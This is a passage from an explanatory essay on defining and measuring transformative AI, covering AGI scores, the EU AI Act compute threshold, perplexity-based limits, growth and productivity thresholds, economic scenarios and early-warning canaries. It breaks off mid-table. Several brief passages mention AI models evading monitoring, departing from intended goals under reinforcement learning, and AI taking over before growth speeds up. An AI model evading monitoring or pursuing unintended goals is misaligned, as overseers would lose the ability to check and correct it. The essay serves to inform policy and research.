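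*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether an AI may wait for a person to prompt it at each step. A system that solves any problem someone gives it and one that finds and solves problems by itself could both score 100%, although the second could replace many more people.

### Ability without effect, and effect without ability

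Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their AGI score measures AI's impact on society, and they say it is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They give separate names to several other kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI. *Pandemic AI* could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. *Cyberwarfare AI* could plan and carry out complex attacks on targets such as power grids. *Replacement AI* would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, which the AGI score leaves out.

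An AI that could engineer a pandemic wouldn't need to understand films, keep a rhythm or read a stranger's face, so it might have a low AGI score and still kill millions of people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term "transformative AI" for similar reasons.

Conversely, very capable systems can have little effect. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but hardly anyone outside the game had to live differently. Generality doesn't guarantee an effect either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a technology must also meet the other criteria for a general-purpose technology before it changes society as a whole.

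Even people who use a capable system may not use its full ability. In a passage reposted by Ftrain, Anthropic compared a METR estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with real use of its coding tool. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the AI ran. Anthropic also pointed out that in real use the model stops to ask questions and people interrupt it, which doesn't happen in the test.

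A profit threshold doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions without being generally intelligent.

### Is AGI a milestone?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people shouldn't treat AGI as a milestone, because there is no capability threshold at which AI will suddenly start to have large effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt about what its builders had achieved. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would learn very little about what to do next. The economic benefits would still depend on complementary inventions and new ways of working, which spread only as fast as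 people and institutions can adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. They therefore reject the idea that AI will reach a level of capability beyond which humanity can't stay in control.

They explain that AGI has many definitions because people care about its expected effects but try to define it by properties of the system. Those properties are only weakly linked to the effects, because the link depends on the environment in which people use the system. They conclude that we could only meaningfully call a system AGI in retrospect. AGI would then be defined by its impact, with the same drawback as Karnofsky's "precipitates", which is that nobody could apply the definition in time to prepare.

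The argument works well against a single threshold for economic change, but less well against thresholds for specific capabilities. Adoption is slow when millions of people have to change how they work, but Pandemic AI would need only one malicious user. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe *Recursive AI*, which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input and produce much more advanced systems. Only one company would have to adopt it, the one that built it for that purpose.

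Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the new systems would still have to spread through the economy, and that the company could limit what its AI controls. Both points are fair, but the second depends on the company wanting to set limits while its rivals keep advancing, and people outside the company would have little say in that decision.

A threshold can also be useful without marking a sudden change. Drivers' reactions don't suddenly worsen at the legal alcohol limit, but the police need a number they can check at the roadside. It is less clear that AGI would make a good legal threshold, because graders could disagree about a system's score.

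### How European law gets from an effect to a number

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from a feared effect and works back to something officials can check. Its rules for general-purpose AI models do this in three steps:

1. **Effect:** a "systemic risk" is one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.
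2. **Capability:** a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
3. **Trigger:** the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

A company can estimate the last figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so the company must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report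 serious incidents.

The computation threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computation. An annex requires the Commission to consider the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results, and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This criterion measures adoption, so two equally capable models can be treated differently because one has more customers.

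The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on the whole of society but doesn't require them to be hard to reverse. A general-purpose model could therefore count as posing a systemic risk because of harm that everyone expected to repair within a year. But when the Commission decides whether to add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome.

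Computation also measures capability imperfectly. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in several jurisdictions assumed AI would advance mainly through larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By then, companies were getting better results by letting models reason for longer when answering. The European threshold doesn't count that extra computation, although it does count fine-tuning before release. Caputo also cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but progress in pretraining has since sped up sharply.

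### Perplexity as a speed limit

The evidence for that acceleration came with a proposal for a different number. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

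*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

A lower loss *L* means better prediction, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that wasn't in their training data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

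Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the recent rate, a model at 0.70 would arrive about eight months after one at 0.80. At the older rate, it would take four and a half years. These figures are rough because OpenAI's sample was small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement but accepts that it could be.

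Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

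Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it for limits. The main one is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise things like solving problems and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses a composite capability score:

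| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

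Kaplan's second objection is that a company could stay within a limit by making its loss look worse without making its model much weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI departing from what people intended.

Comparing the loss of different companies' models is also difficult because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the next word equally well, each giving it a probability of one quarter. The loss is 1.39 for a model that treats the word as one token, but averages 0.69 per token for a model that splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Measuring the loss per character, for example, would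 remove this difference.

Perplexity still has some use. Davidmanheim thinks it would be harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with published weights improve about 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models do overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect.

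### From prediction to society

Researchers can't infer from a loss of 0.69 what AI will do to society. Pachocki acknowledges not knowing which capabilities will appear at that level, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which ones would appear at the earlier levels. Even if researchers could predict the capabilities, they would still need to know who would use the model and for what. A limit at 0.70 would apply to a model whether its developer kept it in a lab or fifty governments used it to run their tax offices.

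Kaplan also wants to track models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would catch progress that perplexity misses, and the last is especially relevant to Recursive AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. All of these measures describe models or the companies that build them, so none would show whether a hospital, for example, could still manage without AI.

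OpenAI's proposal comes closest to the idea of hard-to-reverse change where it allows a limit to be passed only if people can still monitor what models do. Almost anything an AI system did would be harder to undo if people couldn't see it. But monitoring helps mainly with behaviour that people don't want. A perfectly monitored AI could take over a country's small claims courts with everybody's approval, and twenty years later there might be no judges left to take the work back.

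## Defining transformation by economic growth

Economists tend to look for AI's impact in the national accounts. Under a growth threshold, AI is transformative if it makes output or productivity grow some number of times faster than before. This should be easier to check than other impact definitions that use words like "large" or "radical", because it sets a number and relies on data from statistics offices rather than from the companies that build the models. But economists disagree about what to measure and how much growth is enough.

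### Thirty percent a year

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely "explosive growth" was by 2100. He defined it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of every country. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so growth would have to speed up tenfold to reach the threshold. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Davidson's paper points to the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a jump of that size, since typical growth rates then rose from 0.3% to 3%.

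An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, 5 years at 15% and 2.6 years at 30%. At 30%, the economy would grow more than a hundredfold between a child's birth and 18th birthday.

In his report, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson examines whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. He needed an extreme figure because he was testing so extreme a possibility. The obvious reason for doubt is that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

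Davidson looked further back, over the past 10,000 years, during which growth in world output sped up a great deal. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better technology raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's work might restart it, because an economy can spend extra output on building more AI. Davidson found no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI. The 30% threshold works well for that question, but it is less useful for deciding which AI deserves attention, since a great deal could go wrong at 10% growth.

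Kokotajlo quotes a definition by Ajeya Cotra, on which software is transformative if it would cause the same tenfold acceleration once people used it everywhere it was profitable. Unlike definitions that just mention "potential", this one specifies the deployment it assumes, so a model that its developer never releases can still qualify. But statistics offices can't measure growth under hypothetical adoption, so the definition gives up measurability, the main advantage of using growth.

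### Productivity instead of output

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) instead used total factor productivity (TFP) and set a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times its historical average.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains that productivity growth comes from using inputs more effectively, not from working longer hours. A RAND paper describes TFP as a residual. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of better-skilled workers and extra capital from the growth in output per hour.

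GDP rises whenever a country builds data centres, even if nobody ever finds a use for them, whereas total factor productivity (TFP) would not. However, TFP leaves out growth that comes from adding capital, and AI might cause a lot of growth that way, since a company can expand its AI workforce by buying more computers.

The two thresholds are much further apart than "ten times" and "three to five times" suggest. Economists break growth down like this:

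*GDP growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour)*

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the US economy without AI. Total factor productivity grows by 1% a year, capital by 2% and the labour force by 0.33%. Capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. GDP growth is therefore 1 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 0.33), or about 2% a year.

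If total factor productivity (TFP) grew three to five times as fast as usual, with income shares fixed and capital growing as fast as output, GDP would grow by about 5% to 9% a year. For GDP to grow by 30% a year on the same assumptions, TFP would have to grow by about 18% a year, or eighteen times its usual rate.

"At least three to five times" is also an odd minimum, because it is a range. An economy whose TFP growth quadrupled would qualify if the minimum were three but not if it were five. This hardly matters for the authors' purpose, which was to set out a research programme with nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution, the concentration of power, safety and human well-being. They also wanted economists to study how AI might speed up growth, whether by bringing new goods and production methods, making cognitive labour abundant, or creating new kinds of organisation.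 Economists would want to study all of this whether the multiple turned out to be three or five. Some of the challenges, such as the concentration of power, could be serious even if TFP growth only doubled.

### A country of geniuses

The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, described transformative AI by its capabilities when they organised a conference at Stanford in September 2025. They write in the introduction to the conference volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that they asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume a technology like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei's phrase refers to millions of AI systems that match or surpass the brightest people in almost every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Each contributor had to work out what such a technology would mean for one area of economics.

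If the organisers had defined transformative AI by fast economic growth, they would have assumed part of the answer. In one of the papers, Ben Jones argues that even unlimited AI intelligence would not remove the bottlenecks in innovation, because researchers would still have to run physical experiments, regulators would have to approve the results, and people would have to adopt them. AI that ran into these bottlenecks would not have counted as transformative under a growth definition, so Jones could not have asked how they would limit transformative AI's effect on growth.

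In July 2026 the three of them and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement that contains neither kind of threshold. According to Forbes (2026), it warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" over a much shorter time. The statement calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, so a threshold that only later statistics could confirm would have been of little use.

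Economists who start from what AI can do also reach very different conclusions about growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It suggests that growth could rise towards 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically grown. But in a model by RAND, an economy where AI can completely replace workers grows, on average, only 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one where AI just assists them. RAND assumes that the AI is safe and successfully deployed, and describes its results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. On these estimates, growth could stay below Davidson's threshold even if AI replaced every worker.

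Korinek's (2024) essay *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which shares its title with the conference volume, describes earlier scenarios in which output grows more than tenfold within twenty years while wages collapse. Tenfold growth over twenty years averages only about 12% a year, but people living through it would surely call it a transformation.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published, turns assumptions about AI into figures for growth, wages and jobs up to 2030. It divides the US economy into tasks, which either workers or capital can perform. AI can affect only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which account for 62% of employment. Each scenario has five main inputs:

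- the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- how often people use AI when they do those tasks
- how much productivity rises when they use it
- how much of that use replaces a worker instead of helping one
- how many new tasks people take up for each task that AI takes over

Two more inputs describe how hard it is for displaced cognitive workers to change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

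The gain in TFP is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the first three inputs. In the middle scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity.) Whether AI replaces workers or assists them affects who receives the gains, but not this calculation.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
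| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
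| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, because they get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Unemployment among cognitive workers is 17.9%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say none can yet be ruled out. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

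They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and growing by 5.3% a year. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranged from 3% to 19%.

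That agreement is weakened as evidence because only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the researchers took the model's remaining settings from the substantial scenario, which probably pulled the results towards it. The public also disagreed widely on particular points. About three in ten thought AI wouldn't speed up even suitable tasks, while almost half thought it would at least halve the time they take.

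Korinek and colleagues list many things that the model omits. It has no catastrophes, politics, business cycles or financial crises. It also leaves out rapid improvement in robots and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending, which causes more layoffs. AI's use in the home, which lies largely outside GDP, has no value in the model either.

The most important omission for a growth threshold is the effect of research on AI itself. In the model, new ideas raise productivity but don't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, AI has increased the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The paper says that the model therefore can't produce explosive growth driven by research, and that its figures for innovation are probably too low. Davidson's argument depends on this kind of feedback loop, so the lack of 30% growth in the three scenarios isn't evidence against it.

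### Applying the thresholds

Only the extreme scenario makes the choice of threshold matter:

| Scenario | GDP growth | At least 30%? | TFP growth compared with no AI | At least 3 times? | At least 5 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | no | 1.2 times | no | no |
| Substantial | 5.4% | no | 2.3 times | no | no |
| Extreme | 15.4% | no | 7.3 times | yes | yes |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows about half as fast as Davidson's threshold requires, but TFP growth is well above the highest multiple in the other definition. The 1% baseline comes from US growth since the Second World War, and the result would be the same with any baseline up to about 1.5%.

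The length of the period matters more, and neither definition, as reported, specifies how long the faster growth must last. The 7.3% figure covers only the twelve months before the start of 2030. TFP ends up 13.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and nearly all of that gain comes in the three and a half years after mid-2026. TFP growth averages about 4.5% a year over those years, which meets a threshold of three times the baseline but not five times.

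Korinek and colleagues say that AI "transforms the economy" in the extreme scenario, and it would be hard to disagree. Unemployment would exceed its annual peak after the global financial crisis, which was slightly below 10%. The TFP threshold gives the more sensible answer here. Davidson's threshold applies to the whole world, while the model covers only the United States, so the scenario would fall even further short of it if other countries grew more slowly.

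AI could take on a large share of work without pushing growth to 30%. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the tasks that people once did. By the model's equations, even if AI did all of those tasks for free, it would raise TFP by only about 49% in total. Everything else would still need people and ordinary machines, and the economy can't easily replace a nurse's work with more contract reviews, which is the kind of bottleneck Jones describes. To keep growth at 30%, AI would have to keep taking over new kinds of work, including physical work, or keep getting better at research.

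### The same growth in different societies

Two societies can have similar growth and be very different places to live. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust:

| | Wages adjust at once | Wages adjust very slowly |
|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +36.6% | +29.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | −42.2% | +2.8% |
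| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 24.0% |

In the first case, most cognitive workers keep a job but at a drastically lower wage. In the second, nearly a quarter are out of work, and the rest earn slightly more than they would have without AI. A government would need quite different policies for each, but it could learn little from GDP about which one it was facing.

Growth figures don't measure reversibility. Three years of 30% growth would more than double an economy. If a crash in the fourth year wiped out the gain, the figures for the first three years would be the same as if the gain had lasted. An economy can also change permanently without growing that fast, since nine years of 8% growth would double it too.

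Growth figures also don't measure which abilities people have lost. If a firm cuts costs by giving its bookkeeping to AI, its productivity rises by the same amount whether or not anyone there can still do the books. A growth threshold can therefore supply the number that Cremer and Whittlestone's definition lacks for "large", but "hard-to-reverse" still needs a separate test.

### What GDP misses

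GDP also leaves out some of the value that AI creates. In the NBER volume, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise their paper, that statisticians designed GDP for an industrial economy and that it systematically misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If someone gets tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $300, spending on tax advice falls by $300, but the person gets the same advice. Coyle and Poquiz propose broader measures of welfare and real-time data collection.

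Such errors matter more for a low threshold than for a high one. Undercounting growth by two percentage points a year would hide a rise in TFP growth from 1% to 3%, but it would make little difference to an economy growing at 30%. At least for the definition based on TFP, a figure below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence against transformation than a figure above it is for transformation. General-purpose technologies also tend to raise productivity late, so for years a low figure could mean either that AI was having little effect or that firms hadn't finished reorganising around it.

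Counting the share of human tasks that AI can do would avoid some of these problems with prices, but people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States between 1947 and 1987. From 1987 to 2017, people gained about one new task for every two they lost.

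At that later rate, if people start with 100 equally important tasks and AI takes over 50, they also take up 25 new ones. AI then does 50% of the original tasks, 40% of all 125 tasks, and none of the 75 that people now do. Whether AI has reached a 50% threshold therefore depends on which tasks are counted. Fixing the list at a particular date removes this ambiguity, as Karnofsky did in 2016 by referring to the jobs of that year. But the measure then becomes less informative as more people work in jobs that aren't on the list.

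### The case against GDP as a warning

Kokotajlo objects more fundamentally to using GDP to date the arrival of transformative AI or measure how fast AI takes off. He calls GDP "overrated" for these purposes because AI could take over before growth speeds up, as European powers did in his colonial example.

Forecasters have relied heavily on growth figures. Kokotajlo (2020) describes how Paul Christiano used them to define a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. These doublings require annual growth of about 19% and 100% respectively. Kokotajlo also discusses David Roodman's model, whose median projection has world output reaching infinity in 2047, and uses it to calculate a median date of 2037 for transformative AI. Output can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then, and Kokotajlo thinks Roodman would agree that people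 shouldn't use it to forecast AI.

People who treat the start of fast growth as their deadline for being ready could prepare for the wrong event. A government might use AI to win a war or monitor every opponent while the economy grew at 3%. The weapons and software would show up in GDP mainly as ordinary public spending. Neither 30% growth nor a fivefold increase in TFP growth would be a useful warning sign of such uses of AI.

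A reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* challenged its historical argument, because they thought growth was already picking up by 1700 and national figures would be more robust than global ones. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, since growth will presumably speed up there first. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew at 30% while everywhere else grew at 3%, world output would grow by less than 10%. But Kokotajlo thought most of his points still held, and he was right about the main one, because national figures don't help if the decisive change is military or political.

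The best defence of growth thresholds is that a rough number is better than none, since people could argue for decades about whether AI has had a "large" impact. Korinek and colleagues argue that their scenarios can be checked against data from the next few years, so people can restate vague disagreements about AI as disagreements about a few measurable quantities. If GDP growth in 2030 is 2.4%, for example, anyone who expected the extreme scenario will have been wrong.

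This is a good reason to use growth thresholds for claims about the economy, but not for other claims, where a vague description of the relevant change can be more useful than a precise measure of growth. A finance ministry planning for the loss of income tax should watch labour's share of income as well as GDP, but neither measure would be much help to an election commission worried about AI-written propaganda.

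## Why a warning sign must be tied to a named change

A finance ministry worried about income tax and an election commission worried about propaganda need to watch for different things. Writers on AI call an early warning sign a *canary*. Coal miners took canaries underground because bad air harmed the birds before it harmed people, but the birds gave no warning of a flood or a falling roof.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used the word in a 2020 article, which asked what would alert people that superintelligence was close. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, reprints the article with a critic's comments. Etzioni proposed four canaries:

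- AI that sets its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when deciding to work on parallel parking.
- Cars that drive themselves as well as people drive.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans.
- A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni also explained why two famous tests don't qualify as warning signs. A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell from conversation that it isn't human. Etzioni thought a pass would come too late to be a warning, because human-level AI would already have arrived. He discounted victories at games like Go because he thought most of the credit belonged to the engineers who framed the problem and designed the solution.

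Dafoe had used Go as a warning sign. In the podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalls telling friends not to worry yet about AI because machines were still worse than people at Go. When AlphaGo appeared in 2016, he felt that the warning sign had come, and he contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom about working on AI.

Dafoe and Etzioni drew different conclusions from Go, and both could be right. Dafoe took AlphaGo to show that a company could surprise everyone by putting more talent and money into a problem than outsiders realised. Etzioni wanted a sign of general ability, and pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go in a few hours, had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. AlphaGo's success was good evidence that progress could be surprisingly fast, but weak evidence that machines would soon match people at everything.

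Whether something is a warning also depends on which change people fear. A self-driving car may be an early warning of human-level AI, but for a lorry driver it is the feared change itself. Etzioni's reason for rejecting the Turing test would also rule out the self-driving car as a warning that driving jobs are about to disappear.

### From a broad definition to particular canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone credit Etzioni's article with inspiring their use of the term "canaries". All four of Etzioni's canaries were signs of human-level AI, so he didn't need to say what each one was a sign of. Cremer and Whittlestone applied the idea to transformative AI, which they defined broadly enough to cover everything from automated power grids to mass unemployment. They reasoned that they therefore had to define canaries relative to "a specific form of transformative AI or impact".

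They call the thing that a canary warns about a transformative event, and give examples of three kinds:

| Kind of target event | Their example | When it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | when a system has the ability, even if nobody uses it |
| Application | flexible robotics | when the ability works in a usable product |
| Impact | automation of at least half of all jobs | when employers have changed how they work |

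The last column is an interpretation, but it shows why the kind of target matters. The same research result might come two years before a technology and fifteen years before the impact people expect from it.

A warning sign would need a target even if transformative AI were defined more narrowly. If the term meant only HLMI, every canary for transformative AI would be a canary for HLMI, so people could leave the target unstated without confusing anyone. If they leave it unstated under a broad definition, two people can agree that a sign has appeared but prepare for completely different events.

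Even "automation of at least half of all jobs" leaves open which country's jobs count and whether the list is limited to jobs that exist today. It also omits the requirement, in the definition of transformative AI, that the change be hard to reverse. A fuller version might be: "By 2045, AI does the work of half the jobs that existed in Britain in 2025, and employers would need more than five years to return that work to people."

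### One sign and ten possible changes

An invented example shows how much information is lost when nobody names the change. Suppose AI could bring ten hard-to-reverse changes by 2045, each with a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others. One is that the courts become permanently dependent on AI judges. Now suppose a city lets AI decide appeals against parking fines, and that this is four times as likely if the courts are heading for dependence as if they aren't.

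Before the sign, the odds of dependence were 1 to 9. The sign multiplies them by four, making them 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The chance of at least one of the ten changes rises from 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, to 1 − (9/13 × 0.9⁹), or about 73%.

| | Before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Courts depend on AI judges | 10% | 31% |
| Each of the other nine changes | 10% | 10% |
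| At least one of the ten | 65% | 73% |

The justice ministry has learned that a risk it is responsible for has tripled. Someone who asks only whether "transformative AI" is coming sees an already high probability rise slightly, and may reasonably ignore it.

The ministry can also work out whether to act. Suppose it would cost £20 million to keep training enough human judges, and £100 million if the courts became dependent on AI without them. If the training fully prevents that loss, it is worth funding when the chance of dependence is above 20%. Seeing the sign raises the ministry's estimate of that chance from below 20% to above it. The ministry cannot do this calculation for "at least one of the ten", because nobody can say what it would cost to prepare for an unspecified change.

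### How to look for a canary

Cremer and Whittlestone developed their method to fill a gap they saw in research on AI progress. Surveys collect experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but don't reveal why the experts disagree or what is likely to happen before then. Other researchers track progress in detail without working out which results matter most for society. The method is meant to identify the advances that deserve attention now because of what they could lead to.

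It assumes that abilities tend to develop in sequence, and that some of them unlock many others. Cremer and Whittlestone's examples include a musical forerunner of language that may have made grammar possible in early humans. They also mention neural networks with many layers, which led to fast progress in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech. The evidence from AI is more relevant than the evidence from humans, because machines don't have to learn things in the order people did. For example, computers played world-class chess long before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog.

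The method has three steps, and people need to know the target event for each of them.

To collect milestones, researchers ask experts what stands between current AI and the target event. For HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone recommend combining computer scientists with psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal cognition. For election manipulation, they would start with people who run online political campaigns. They advise against asking people to predict things outside their expertise. A machine learning researcher, for example, may not know the milestones on the way to human-level AI but does know what today's methods can't do. If the researcher says a system forgets old tasks when it learns new ones, "learning without forgetting" becomes a milestone.

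The experts draw a graph in which arrows connect the milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means at least that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely, and in some studies it could mean that the first is necessary. Experts can draw separate graphs and merge them, or draw one together and vote on whatever they can't settle. They can give the arrows different strengths and simulate the result on a computer, although Cremer and Whittlestone warn that numbers may give a false sense of certainty about very broad questions. The experts use the target to decide where the graph ends and which connections are worth arguing about.

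The 2020 paper chooses the milestones with the most outgoing arrows as canaries. The 2021 version also includes bottlenecks, which are milestones that can't be bypassed on the way to something important. It adds that the milestones a canary unlocks should be prerequisites for the target event, so arrows that lead elsewhere shouldn't count. The experts still have to judge how many arrows are enough.

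### The same graph with two targets

Consider a made-up graph with seven milestones, *a* to *g*, and two target events:

- *a* leads to *b*, *c* and *d*.
- *e* leads to *d*, *f* and *g*.
- *b*, *c* and *d* lead to target 1.
- *f* and *g* lead to target 2.

If nobody names a target, *a* and *e* tie with three outgoing arrows each. With a target, only the arrows on a route to it count:

| Milestone | All outgoing arrows | On a route to target 1 | On a route to target 2 |
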